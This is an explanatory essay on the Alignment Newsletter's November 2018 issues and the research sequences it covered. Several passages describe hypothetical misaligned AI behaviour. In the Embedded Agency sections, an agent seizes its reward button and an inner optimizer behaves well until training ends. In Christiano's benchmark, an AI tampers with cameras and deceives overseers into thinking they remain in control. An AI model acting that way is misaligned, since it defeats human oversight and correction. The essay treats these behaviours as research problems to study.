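# The Alignment Newsletter in November 2018, the Alignment Forum's launch month

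## What was the Alignment Newsletter, and what changed when the Alignment Forum opened?

The Alignment Newsletter (AN) was a weekly email digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. Rohin Shah started it in April 2018, while he was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. He wrote most of it until it stopped in 2022. Each issue listed new papers and blog posts and summarized some of them, often with a signed opinion. On 29 October 2018, a week before issue 31, the team behind the discussion site LessWrong opened the AI Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, with three long series of introductory posts, one of which Shah edited. The four November issues, AN #31 to AN #34, followed the series as they came out.

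### From spreadsheet to email

The newsletter began when someone at a CHAI seminar suggested that members take turns finding new papers and sending them round. Shah already had a system for doing this and volunteered to do it alone. The first public issue followed a little under two months of internal emails and went to Shah and one test recipient. The second went to 141 subscribers.

In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah told readers to think of the project as a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers, with the weekly email as its changelog. The spreadsheet held the category, summary and opinion for each paper or post, along with the summarizer's name. A script turned the new entries into an email. To catch mistakes, it threw an error if an entry had an opinion but no summary, or if the summarizer's name was anything other than "Richard", "Dan H" or a blank, which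 meant Shah. Richard Ngo had volunteered in September 2018 to cover a variety of topics. Dan Hendrycks joined soon after and wrote about robustness (whether a system keeps working on unusual or hostile inputs) and uncertainty.

Each issue opened with highlights, the one or two items Shah most wanted people to read. Technical alignment work followed, under headings such as "Learning human intent" and "Verification", then strategy and policy, then "Other progress in AI". Some entries had a summary and an opinion, some had only a summary, and many were just a title with a link. Shah started including bare links in the fourth internal email, having found that there was too much to summarize. The summaries kept getting longer. They were first meant to help researchers decide whether to read a paper, but Shah later wanted the longer ones to make reading it unnecessary.

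Shah spent about 15 hours on each issue, and Ngo and Hendrycks together added two to five. Over the first year, Shah spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter. Of those, 300 to 400 would otherwise have gone to something else, roughly as much time as two of Shah's research projects had taken together.

The newsletter grew from 653 subscribers at AN #30 to 689 at AN #31, one of only seven weeks in the first year when it gained more than 25. Shah credited a blog post about favorite newsletters that Rosie Campbell had published on 29 October, the day the Forum opened. By April 2019 there were 889 subscribers. Shah estimated that at most 100 to 200 of them were safety or policy researchers, because the field was no larger than that. To learn about the rest, Shah looked up 25 subscribers at random. Six were researchers with no public interest in catastrophic risk from AI, and five could not be identified.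 The reason for subscribing remained unknown for nearly everyone Shah did not already know.

### The Forum and its three sequences

Before the Forum, alignment researchers published on the OpenAI blog, DeepMind's safety blog, AI-Alignment.com, LessWrong, and a small forum for mathematical work on ideal agents. Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock, who built the new site, wanted one hub where people from all these groups could talk and newcomers could get started. They thought a field in this position might have invested in a conference or a journal two decades earlier, but that an online forum could offer faster and broader peer review.

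Anyone could read the Alignment Forum, but only members could post or comment there. It had 50 to 100 members at launch, and the team expected that number to grow rarely and slowly. Members' posts and comments also appeared automatically on LessWrong, where anyone could reply. Members could promote a non-member's post or comment from LessWrong to the Forum if they thought it was good enough. The two sites shared accounts but kept separate reputation scores.

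The team had surveyed the people it invited to the trial version, and 34 answered. They rated how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything they saw). New theoretical work averaged 4.4, new work on machine learning 4.2, and attempts to explain or summarize existing research 3.7. These future members wanted new results more than introductions, but the forum launched with introductions anyway because the other half of the plan was to bring in people who were not yet members.

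The introductions came as three "sequences", ordered series of posts meant to be read as one work. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wrote *Embedded Agency*, about agents that are part of the world they act on. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, wrote *Iterated Amplification*, about training an AI to match what a human can do with help from earlier copies of that AI. Shah wrote and compiled *Value Learning*, about inferring what people want from their behavior. The plan was to publish about one post a day across all three for six to eight weeks. In his preface, Christiano announced a value learning post for the next day and the next amplification post for Tuesday 13 November.

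That schedule made it hard for Shah to choose highlights. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #31*, welcomed the Forum and noted that the sequences were meant to teach the field's key ideas, so nearly every post in them would deserve to be highlighted. Highlighting them all would have made the highlights useless as a filter, so Shah gave each sequence its own category, with weekly summaries, and asked readers to treat everything in it as highlighted. AN #32 opened with a reminder to do so. Anyone who reads only the highlights of these issues will miss most of what Shah thought mattered that month.

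Shah believed opinions were the newsletter's key feature, because authors naturally think well of their own work and readers benefit from hearing from someone who did not do it. A weakness of the arrangement was that the newsletter had no such person for *Value Learning*. AN #31 and AN #32 summarized seven posts from that sequence without giving an opinion on any of them, whereas most of the *Embedded Agency* entries include one. Shah later said he worried about the lack of a fresh perspective on such posts and saw no obvious easy fix.

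### A little vocabulary

Shah wrote for technical researchers and used jargon that the issues mostly left unexplained. An *agent* is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes or actions, and *reinforcement learning* trains a program by having it try actions and adjust its policy to collect more reward. A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones, and the textbook ideal of a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure used in place of a goal stops tracking that goal when it is optimized hard.

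One of the highlights of AN #31 includes an example of Goodhart's law. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards at OpenAI wanted an agent to explore. In earlier work, OpenAI researchers had used surprise as a proxy for novelty, giving the agent a bonus whenever it failed to predict what would happen next. But television static is always unpredictable, so an agent trained to maximize the bonus could keep collecting it by standing in front of a television instead of exploring.

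Their fix, Random Network Distillation, changes what the agent has to predict. One neural network has fixed random weights and turns each state of the game into an arbitrary output. A second network with the same architecture learns to predict that output, and the agent's bonus is proportional to the prediction error. The error is small in places the agent has visited often, because the predictor has been trained on them, and large in new places. The random network always gives the same output for the same input, and the predictor can match it exactly because they share an architecture, so the error does not stay high merely because the next moment is unpredictable. With this bonus the agent beat average human performance on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game notorious for requiring a lot of exploration to score at all. Ngo, who summarized the work, called it an important step forward.

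### What was in the four issues

All four issues appeared on Mondays, going by the dates on LessWrong and on GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative site for reading the same posts.

| Issue | Date (2018) | Highlights | Sequence posts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AN #31 | 5 November | Launch of the AI Alignment Forum; Random Network Distillation (OpenAI) | *Embedded Agency*: Embedded Agents, Decision Theory, Embedded World-Models, Robust Delegation. *Value Learning*: Preface, What is ambitious value learning?, The easy goal inference problem is still hard, Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever |
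| AN #32 | 12 November | Spinning Up in Deep RL, a free course from OpenAI | *Embedded Agency*: Embedded World-Models (additions), Subsystem Alignment, Embedded Curiosities. *Iterated Amplification*: Preface. *Value Learning*: Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification, Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning, Future directions for ambitious value learning |
| AN #33 | 19 November | Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari | *Embedded Agency*: full-text version. *Iterated Amplification*: The Steering Problem, Clarifying "AI Alignment", An unaligned benchmark. *Fixed Points*: Exercises |
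| AN #34 | 26 November | Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling (DeepMind) | *Iterated Amplification*: Prosaic AI alignment, Approval-directed agents (two posts), Approval-directed bootstrapping, Humans Consulting HCH. *Fixed Points*: Discussion |

The balance among the sequences shifted over the month. *Embedded Agency* was essentially over by AN #32, *Value Learning* did not appear again that month after the same issue, and by AN #34 five of the six posts were Christiano's. The *Fixed Points* posts belonged to a fourth sequence, which Garrabrant began in mid-November to teach the mathematics behind MIRI's kind of research.

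The issues also covered a wide range of topics outside the sequences. In AN #32 Ngo summarized Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers whether there is some level of technology at which civilization almost certainly destroys itself unless it has unprecedented policing or global governance. Bostrom's example is the atom bomb, which happens to need plutonium or uranium, both hard to get. If common materials had been enough to start a nuclear chain reaction, Bostrom argues, civilization would probably have collapsed, because some people would have used such bombs and states have limited power to prevent it. Of four possible remedies (restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance), Bostrom thinks the last two are the most promising, but grants that they raise the risk of totalitarianism.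 He claims only that nobody is entitled to be confident that the hypothesis is false. Ngo hoped the paper would prompt much more analysis.

AN #33 covered a strategic question about an existing model of a race to build advanced AI. In the model, teams oddly behave less safely when they know more about each other's capabilities. A forum user writing as "rk" attributed this to an abrupt jump in the odds of winning. With perfect information, the team that spends the most on the race is certain to win, so when two teams are level, a tiny bit of extra spending turns certain defeat into certain victory, and both will sacrifice safety to get it. With some uncertainty about who will win, extra spending only slightly improves a team's chances, and spending on safety starts to look more worthwhile. Shah found this more satisfying than the original explanation. He added that real races mostly lack this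 jump, because nobody knows who will win and coming second can still bring large benefits, so letting teams know more about each other is probably not a problem.

Near the bottom of AN #32, a list headed "Deep learning" links to Google's announcement that it was releasing BERT, a language model that had learned from large amounts of ordinary text before being adapted to particular tasks. The newsletter gave no summary or opinion. This was a minor omission, since as a rule most links went without a summary, and the newsletter was about alignment, not language processing. Still, the systems discussed in these four issues mostly played video games, while today's leading AI systems descend from the line of work that included BERT.

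### How to read the opinions

When Shah designed the newsletter, one of the first decisions was not to publish strong criticism of any particular piece of research. The newsletter had a public edition and a private one that circulated inside CHAI. Both editions came from the same spreadsheet, but strong critiques appeared only in the private one, so the politeness of these public issues doesn't imply agreement.

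Shah gave three reasons in the retrospective. First, the criticism might be wrong. When a paper made a bad first impression, Shah was roughly 90% confident that talking to its authors would improve that impression, because they know more about why an approach might work than they manage to write down. Second, the newsletter could contribute to an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because their colleagues hold it and then count the agreement as further evidence. Nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so a mistake in it could spread widely. Third, Shah didn't want to alienate people.

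Shah admitted that the policy had drawbacks. Leaving things out makes it easier to give a false impression by accident, and researchers make progress partly by disagreeing in public. Shah answered the second point by saying that the arguments could happen outside the newsletter, in Forum comments, emails and conversation. That works well enough for the people involved, but someone reading the archive years later can see only the public part.

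Most of the criticism that survives in public is mild. Ngo found it "a little unclear" how much of one reinforcement learning paper was new, and was "somewhat concerned" that the test tasks in another were too simple. It seems fair to assume that the writer's doubts were at least as strong as remarks like these suggest. When Shah wrote at length about a disagreement, as with parts of *Embedded Agency* and with DeepMind's plan in AN #34, the length is a better guide than the tone to how strong the disagreement was.

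Shah also gave more explicit signals, such as a warning about "ramblings" above two of the opinions on *Embedded Agency* and a note in AN #33 that Shah had so far read only the abstract of one paper. Shah claimed to have no opinion worth giving on the fixed-point exercises, not being an expert on *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of what ideal reasoning and agency are. Shah later acknowledged that the newsletter often didn't cover good work in agent foundations because it was hard to understand. This gap shows in November, when AN #32 and AN #33 each listed one post under "Agent foundations", without a summary. The newsletter covered MIRI's work in depth that month only because Garrabrant and Demski had turned it into a sequence for beginners.

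Shah was not very worried about cascades. Each issue covered so much that no single idea was likely to take over the field, so the only remaining concern was the big recurring themes. The clearest of these was Shah's opposition to what the retrospective calls the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm, after Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the two writers most associated with the older case for AI risk. But after a year of the newsletter, Shah still saw that paradigm all over the field.

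Readers who replied to the retrospective mostly agreed that the danger was small. One argued that the format protects people, since anyone can see that they are reading a newsletter and that the opinion isn't from the paper's authors. Shah answered that people also know when they are reading journalism, and still agree with it uncritically. But Shah thought the newsletter differed from journalism in visibly separating the summarizer's opinion from the authors'. Shah called this the main reason for not worrying much about cascades, but wasn't confident that it was enough. As a remedy, the first reader suggested that two contributors publish different opinions of the same paper. Another reader thought the ban on strong criticism was sensible, but noted that mild opinions gave readers less reason to correct anything.

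Corrections were scarce. Apart from one colleague at CHAI, Shah heard from someone about the content perhaps once every three or four weeks. Shah's index of issues, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), lists the four November issues with 17 to 24 points each and no comments on LessWrong. Shah had come to the field recently when writing the opinions in them. In 2021, Shah said that views which once seemed to change wildly every couple of months had settled only after the newsletter's first year, which was still under way in November 2018.

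### What became of the newsletter and the Forum

The Forum added to a workload that Shah already doubted was sustainable. In the April 2019 retrospective, Shah predicted that the newsletter would cover less and less of the field, but then recruited help instead. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reported that September that the newsletter had eight active summarizers, all of whom could choose to be paid, and that Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher. The list reached 2,443 subscribers by April 2021. By then most of the contributors had gradually stopped contributing, and the newsletter covered fewer items at greater length, chosen partly for how well they fitted Shah's own view of alignment. Shah warned readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of other people's work.

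The newsletter had more than 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page, and by then Shah was working at DeepMind. AN #172, titled "Sorry for the long hiatus!", came out that year. AN #173 followed and covered DeepMind's recent language models. The *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, an audio edition read by Robert Miles, released its version of AN #173 on 21 July 2022. Neither the podcast nor Shah's index lists a later issue. The Forum is still running, and its launch FAQ still points newcomers to the three sequences.

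## What did the newsletter say about Embedded Agency, and where did Shah disagree?

Most theories of rational choice place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* is about the problems that arise when the agent is part of that world. Demski and Garrabrant explain the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game by watching a screen and pressing buttons, and he can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives in the real world. She is smaller than it and made of the same stuff, so she can't model all of it, and she has to reason about her own choices too.

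*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the paper version of the sequence, uses AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, as its model of Alexei. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. It drops the programs that its observations contradict, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But no computer could run AIXI, so it could not exist inside any of the environments it considers.

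In AN #31 Shah barely summarized the opening post, because he thought it was already a good summary, and told readers to read it in full. The later posts sort Emmy's difficulties into decision theory, world-models, delegation to successors, and conflict among an agent's own parts, and Shah made a different comment on each.

### Decision theory

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent is a program that knows its own source code and the code of its tiny universe, which pays out whichever amount the agent takes. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is bigger than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. No such proof should exist, so the agent should take the $10.

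Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent eventually finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
2. P is then true. The agent took the $5 and got $5. It did not take the $10, and in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever comes after it, so "if I take the $10 I get $0" is true too.
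3. The agent can work through steps 1 and 2 for itself. So it can prove that if P has a proof, P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. So P does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

More thinking doesn't help, because the belief about the $10, though it looks false, is self-fulfilling. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged the example slightly by making $5 the action that follows a proof and $10 the default. An agent that searches for proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first one it finds takes the $10 here. But spurious proofs can also be short, and the agent may find them first in a universe that is harder to predict.

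Using probability instead of logic fails in a different way. An action is usually evaluated by calculating how likely each result is given that action, which requires dividing by the probability of the action. If the agent knows it won't take the $10, that probability is zero and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant argue that the problem remains even if an agent is never quite certain what it will do. They describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to come with insanity and other trouble, so it keeps going left. Its probabilities are well defined, but they describe what happens when it goes right because of damage, not what would happen if it went right while working normally.

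Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, gives it real experience to learn from. This works in many cases, but it fails when doing something once at random has a different result from being the sort of agent that does it. For example, an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character might not predict or punish a single random theft by someone applying to be a security guard, but would reject an applicant with a settled policy of stealing.

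Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has the agent do whatever its earlier self would have wanted to commit to. A card game shows the advantage. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then gives his probability that it is high. She loses $1 if he is sure it's high, 25 cents if he thinks the odds are even, and nothing if he is sure it's low. When her card is low, she is tempted to show it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, she loses 25 cents every time, so an agent using UDT would never show a card. But UDT assumes that the earlier self could foresee every situation that might come up, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

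Shah warned at the start of his opinion that it contained ramblings. He noted that people handle some counterfactuals easily ("what if I took the $10"), can't handle others at all ("what if 2+2=3"), and argue about the rest. For example, to say what would happen if a country legalized drugs, you have to decide whether public opinion has changed too. This made him pessimistic about finding a "correct" counterfactual. He guessed that people build causal models of some parts of the world, especially of their own actions, and that disagreements about counterfactuals are really disagreements about those models.

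On Shah's account, there may be nothing to find beyond ordinary causal learning. Demski and Garrabrant had considered a similar view. They allow that there may be no correct counterfactuals, but say that calling them subjective doesn't solve the mystery, since people do somehow choose the $10. Shah conceded that his suggestion only moves the question to how people build causal models. He also conceded that it would probably get "Newcomblike" problems wrong, in which the world contains a copy of the agent or a good predictor of it. He could imagine it being enough for making good decisions in the actual universe, which is a more modest goal than the sequence's.

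### World-models

Bayesian reasoning starts from a set of hypotheses and shifts belief towards those that predict well. Its strongest guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses is true. An embedded agent's hypotheses never include the truth, because a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent, which the agent can't hold. Without that assumption, AIXI's predictions are still not much worse than those of any computable predictor, but nobody has shown that its actions are good. More generally, a Bayesian reasoner's beliefs can swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of hidden quantities can be badly wrong.

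Other agents make the problem worse. AN #32 used rock-paper-scissors to illustrate this *grain-of-truth problem*, named for starting beliefs that contain not even a grain of truth. If you predict your opponent's move and play whatever beats it, an opponent who can predict you will play something else, and your model was wrong. Any deterministic prediction fails this way. Game theory avoids the problem by having both players choose at random, but it treats players as a special kind of object, separate from the rest of the world. *Reflective oracles*, a device that Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano published in 2015, let agents reason about each other as ordinary parts of the environment. The oracles answer at random where a definite answer would create a paradox, but the approach still needs unlimited computing power.

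An agent might also know the exact laws of physics and be unable to work out what follows from them. Standard probability theory can't represent this *logical uncertainty*, since it assigns probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what the agent believes. One could try giving probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and updating as proofs come in. But no computable set of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough theory, so the truth is again missing from the hypotheses and the beliefs oscillate. The usual test of good beliefs is that no series of bets could exploit them for a sure profit. *Logical induction*, a method that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, weakens this test by counting only bets that somebody could work out quickly.

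Finally, people care about things like chairs and happiness, which appear only in high-level descriptions of the world. An *ontological crisis* occurs when an agent adopts a better model of the world that no longer contains something it valued. Shah compared this to discovering that "happiness" is not a coherent concept.

Shah warned that this opinion, too, was ramblings, but here he was more worried than the sequence's critics usually are. He could name approximate solutions for decision theory that don't obviously fail as systems get more capable, such as learning from experience which ways of deciding tend to work. He was less sure about the grain-of-truth problem. Machine learning researchers already knew that a model of the wrong form can give very bad results (the value learning posts make the same point about models of humans). If the evidence rules out every hypothesis, a Bayesian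 ends up with the one it has disproved least, and a logician gets an error. His best answer was that reinforcement learning agents that learn a model of their environment don't *obviously* fail at scale.

### Robust delegation

An agent that can improve itself, or build something smarter than itself, needs to trust the result. It can't check by predicting what the successor will do, because if it could, it wouldn't need the successor. MIRI calls this kind of trust *Vingean reflection*. People manage it in small ways, such as when they plan a route to a new city and trust their future selves with the individual steps. Formal agents tend to fail in one of two ways. If they trust a future self because they trust their own reasoning, they become inconsistent, again because of Löb's theorem. If they trust it for no reason, they can put a task off forever, always confident that they'll do it later.

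The successor has difficulties too. Demski and Garrabrant compare the successor to an adult trying to help a toddler get what it wants. The toddler may have no consistent goals, and clever questioning could make it appear to want almost anything.

Embedded Agency also splits Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. First, a basketball coach who picks players by height alone will find them less good than their height suggested, because height and ability are imperfectly correlated. Second, very hard optimization can reach extreme cases where the correlation no longer holds. Third, a measure can be correlated with a goal without causing it, so raising the measure doesn't advance the goal, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain. Fourth, a search over enough options may find something that is itself gaming the measure.

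One partial remedy, Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, starts from a set of actions whose average error the designer trusts to be below some amount c. It picks at random from the fraction f of them that look best. In the worst case all the error is in that fraction, so the expected overestimate is at most c/f. If f is 1%, that is up to 100 times c. The designer still has to find a trustworthy set of actions, and nothing in the design leads a quantilizer to build successors that are also quantilizers.

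If AIXI's programmers reward it by pressing a button, AIXI does best by seizing the button, which is called *wireheading*. Putting the button in a guarded box only makes it harder to seize. Shah's summary included a fix that does help, which is to have the agent score each plan's expected outcome with its *current* utility function, so that plans to tamper with that function score low. *Embedded Agency* adds that even with this fix, an agent that is still learning what people want could drug them into wanting something easier to provide.

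Shah held back his opinion on all this. He said it was much closer to what he usually thought about, and that he had a lot of thoughts that would take a while to untangle, so he hoped to write them up in the second part of *Value Learning*. He did report a concern from the sequence about amplification, another proposed route to a trusted successor, which is that breaking a problem into pieces might create harmful computations among the pieces.

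### Subsystem alignment

Suppose an agent has two parts, one that models the world and one that picks actions to increase some quantity in that model. The second part could succeed by fooling the first. Demski and Garrabrant call this a straw design, but they think real agents will have parts with different goals, because splitting a problem up may be the only efficient way to solve it. For example, an agent building a house might create a subagent to build the stairs, which may harm the rest of the house if the stairs are its only goal.

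Shah objected that this assumes subagents with long-term goals. A subagent could instead work under a time limit, with a restricted set of actions, or using only "normal" strategies. For example, when Shah wrote the newsletter, he just aimed to write a good one, without thinking about how it served his overall goals, but he did not recheck every word until the moment of sending. He wrote that it would be wrong to think of "newsletter-Rohin" as having a long-term preference for the best possible newsletter.

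I think this is a good reply for subagents that somebody designs, and the paper partly agrees, saying that such cases might not be that difficult. But it doesn't help with subagents that nobody designed. Machine learning searches a huge space of possible programs, and for a hard enough problem, the program it finds may itself search for ways to achieve some goal. The paper calls the original search the *base optimizer* and the program it finds a *mesa-optimizer*, which Shah called an "inner optimizer". The search selects a mesa-optimizer only if its goal produces good results in training, but that goal may not be the one the designers intended.

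The standard analogy is evolution, which selects for reproduction but produced humans, who want many other things and sometimes use birth control. A capable inner optimizer might work out that it is in training and behave well until training ends. Testing is a weak defense. Suppose a program must only ever print 1, and printing a 0 is a disaster. If testers can't read the code, they can only watch the output. The longest possible run of 1s before a first 0 grows faster with the length of the program than any computable function, so in the worst case no practical amount of watching is enough.

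Shah agreed "quite strongly" here. He thought inner optimizers were quite likely, though not guaranteed, and could lead to catastrophe if left unchecked. MIRI was then announcing a forthcoming paper, "The Inner Alignment Problem", by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others. The same five published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* in 2019.

A later forum post, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objects to the analogy. It points out that a genome is small, so evolution favored compact solutions such as general-purpose search, while neural networks have far more parameters than they need and are not under that pressure. John Wentworth replied with two other reasons to expect search, one of which is that general-purpose heuristics exist. The objection concerns how likely inner optimizers are to appear and doesn't address how dangerous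 they would be.

### Is there a clean theory to find?

Garrabrant ended the sequence by explaining why anyone should work on embedded agency. In MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), he worried that the basic concepts of agency break down for realistic agents, that developers might still be relying on them when they build something powerful, and that ordinary AI research was unlikely to fix them along the way. He said he was not linking each puzzle to a particular way AI could go wrong, and he did not imagine a future system failing because it was "too Bayesian". He recommended approaching the work with curiosity because people who want a solution quickly tend to rely on any shaky premises they already have. Under the opening post, *Embedded Agents*, he answered a question about the other major parts of the problem with "That is what I am trying to figure out."

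Shah was "definitely on board" with curiosity-driven research. He disagreed mainly in being less confident than he perceived MIRI to be that anyone could write down a clean formulation of intelligence. He wouldn't have been surprised if intelligence depended a lot on the environment. He added that he was not particularly confident about this and would not want to move everyone at MIRI to applied work. Shah kept harsh criticism out of the public edition, but his hedging here reads to me like real uncertainty. He was still arguing the point with Demski long afterwards.

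AN #32 also carried a sharper criticism. In *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, nostalgebraist (2018) argued that theories like AIXI's define the ideal as a search over all the practical strategies. The search is not itself practical, so a real agent can only be one of the strategies, and the ideal gives it no guidance. Saying that the agent approximates the ideal is like saying that a strong chess player approximates the rule "consult every possible player and weight their moves by past success". The player may make similar moves, but does not choose them that way.

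Shah broadly agreed but thought the argument went too far. Bayes' rule is an ideal of this sort, and knowing it does help people make decisions, because it tells them how to weigh hypotheses against evidence even when they can consider only a few. So he rejected nostalgebraist's conclusion that one can't reasonably want a version of such theories for embedded agents. In the comments, nostalgebraist replied that the practical lore usually comes before the ideal, an objection I find fairly strong, and gave the example that "We didn't get neural networks from Bayesian first principles."

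Another commenter mentioned versions of AIXI built on reflective oracles, which can exist in the same world and reach an equilibrium. nostalgebraist had classed that work as game theory and accepted that it was relevant. But although it explains why an agent with unlimited computing power is well designed, it doesn't show whether a real robot is.

Shah traced his doubt to Richard Ngo's September 2018 essay "Realism about rationality". Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum, which physicists describe with an equation, or more like evolutionary fitness, which depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings. He suspected that enthusiasm for MIRI's work came from expecting intelligence to be like momentum.

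Demski later replied that this was not his crux. He thought rationality was closer to fitness but still worth studying. Biologists can't write down a fitness function for a given animal, but they should still want the theory of evolution. He also told Ngo that MIRI's work was largely an attempt to adapt ideal rationality to real-world limits, and gave logical induction as an example. Ngo doubted that this would achieve much if the ideal was incoherent.

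Shah then restated the disagreement in terms of engineering. Programmers can build a search engine on top of logic gates because gates behave so predictably that nobody has to think about them. Shah guessed that a theory of rationality couldn't be precise enough to support layers of further ideas in the same way, and Demski accepted this as the better statement of the crux. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, breaks Shah's case into three premises: imprecise theories can't support things two or more levels above them, real AI systems are that far above any theory of embedded rationality, and such theories will always be imprecise. According to the page, Demski would probably reject the last premise, while Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI would probably reject the first.

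Some years later, Ngo wrote that he now basically endorsed something very close to the view he had criticized.

### MIRI stops publishing by default

On 22 November 2018, two weeks after the sequence ended, MIRI announced that it had other research under way and would not describe most of it. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, said that work on embedded agency would continue alongside new projects that tested ideas by writing software. One theme was a new basis for optimization that would be easier to understand and direct than *gradient descent*, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks.

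Soares called the aim of both the old and the new work *deconfusion*, which he described as being able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians in 1700. Students today can learn to reason about it correctly because later mathematicians worked out the concepts. He feared that researchers could build very capable AI without this clarity, since evolution built human brains with no understanding at all.

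Shah covered the announcement in *Alignment Newsletter* #34. He wrote that there weren't enough technical details for him to say anything useful about the research. He broadly supported deconfusion, but compared with MIRI he was either less optimistic that it could be done or more optimistic about succeeding with existing concepts, and "probably both". Keeping research unpublished by default seemed reasonable to him given MIRI's views, though he hadn't thought about it much.

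That was generous, since Soares himself acknowledged that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. Once the details were private too, outsiders had almost no evidence to judge by, and a newsletter that depended on public work could not follow the new projects at all.

They did not work out as hoped, and MIRI moved away from them in 2020. In 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research. The older, public line of work lasted longer. Garrabrant went on to develop *Finite Factored Sets*, a mathematical framework for inferring the order of events in time. MIRI reported this work in its updates, along with a debate between him and Shah about whether the first very capable AI systems should avoid modeling humans.

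## How did the newsletter explain Iterated Amplification, and why did Shah favour it?

Iterated amplification is Paul Christiano's proposal for training an AI on tasks that are too hard for a person to judge. A person works on a task with help from several copies of an AI, and developers then train a new AI to give the same answers as the group, but faster. Copies of the new AI help the person with harder tasks, and the cycle repeats. Christiano wanted a method that would work with existing machine learning, whereas MIRI wanted a better theory of agency before anyone built a powerful agent.

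In *Iterated Amplification*, Christiano (2018) spent four posts on the problem, which he called "both narrower and broader than you might expect", before turning to the intuitions behind a solution. AN #33 and AN #34 followed his order, so the November issues mostly explained why someone might want iterated amplification. Shah did not summarize the loop itself until AN #35, in early December.

### From steering to alignment

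The first post is about how researchers would use human mental abilities if they had already reproduced them. Suppose you have black boxes that can answer questions, learn from examples and pursue rewards as well as a particular human, Hugh. The *steering problem* is to write a program that uses these boxes and is as useful as Hugh would be if he were trying to help.

Christiano's example is an AI that has to run an academic conference. Its designers could try to write down what makes a conference good, but the list would be very long and they would miss things. They could have the AI imitate successful organizers, but it would never do better than those organizers. Or they could have it maximize attendees' satisfaction, but if they measured that with a cheap survey, the AI would design the conference to do well on the survey. Delegating to a person who cares how the conference goes is much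 easier.

Shah liked the post because it treated AI capabilities as something to put to good use, rather than as opposed to AI safety. But he noted that if the aim is to prevent an existential catastrophe, someone also has to argue either that AI won't be that dangerous before it reaches human level or that the solutions will work on weaker systems too. He mostly agreed with the first claim.

The second post defines an AI as *aligned* with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Suppose an assistant buys Hugh apples because it thinks he likes them, when he actually prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned under this definition because it was trying to get Hugh what he wanted. Teaching it more about Hugh would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano admitted that the definition was very imprecise, since nobody knows exactly what it means for a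 neural network to "try" to do something. Like MIRI, he used the example of evolution to warn against inferring an AI's motives directly from its training objective. He later called alignment in this narrow sense *intent alignment*.

### The system to beat

Next, Christiano described a powerful AI that programmers could have started building in 2018 and that he thought would be dangerous. It is roughly the algorithm behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with two changes. AlphaGo knew the rules of Go, but nobody can write down the rules of the real world, so this system learns a *world model* that predicts what it will observe after each action. It also learns a reward model from the scores people give to sequences of actions and predicted observations. It then searches for plans that the reward model scores highly, and trains its policy to pick such actions directly.

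Christiano expected two kinds of failure, the first of which is a failure of specification. People score what they can see, so the system looks for plans whose results look good. Once the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, the easiest way to get those results may be to interfere with the cameras. Asking people to check that they are still in control doesn't help much, because the system can also make them think they are.

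The second is a failure of robustness. Training could produce an inner optimizer, a risk that also worried MIRI, and the reward model could be wrong in unfamiliar situations. A system with more control over its surroundings can reach stranger situations, and its search picks out the ones that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

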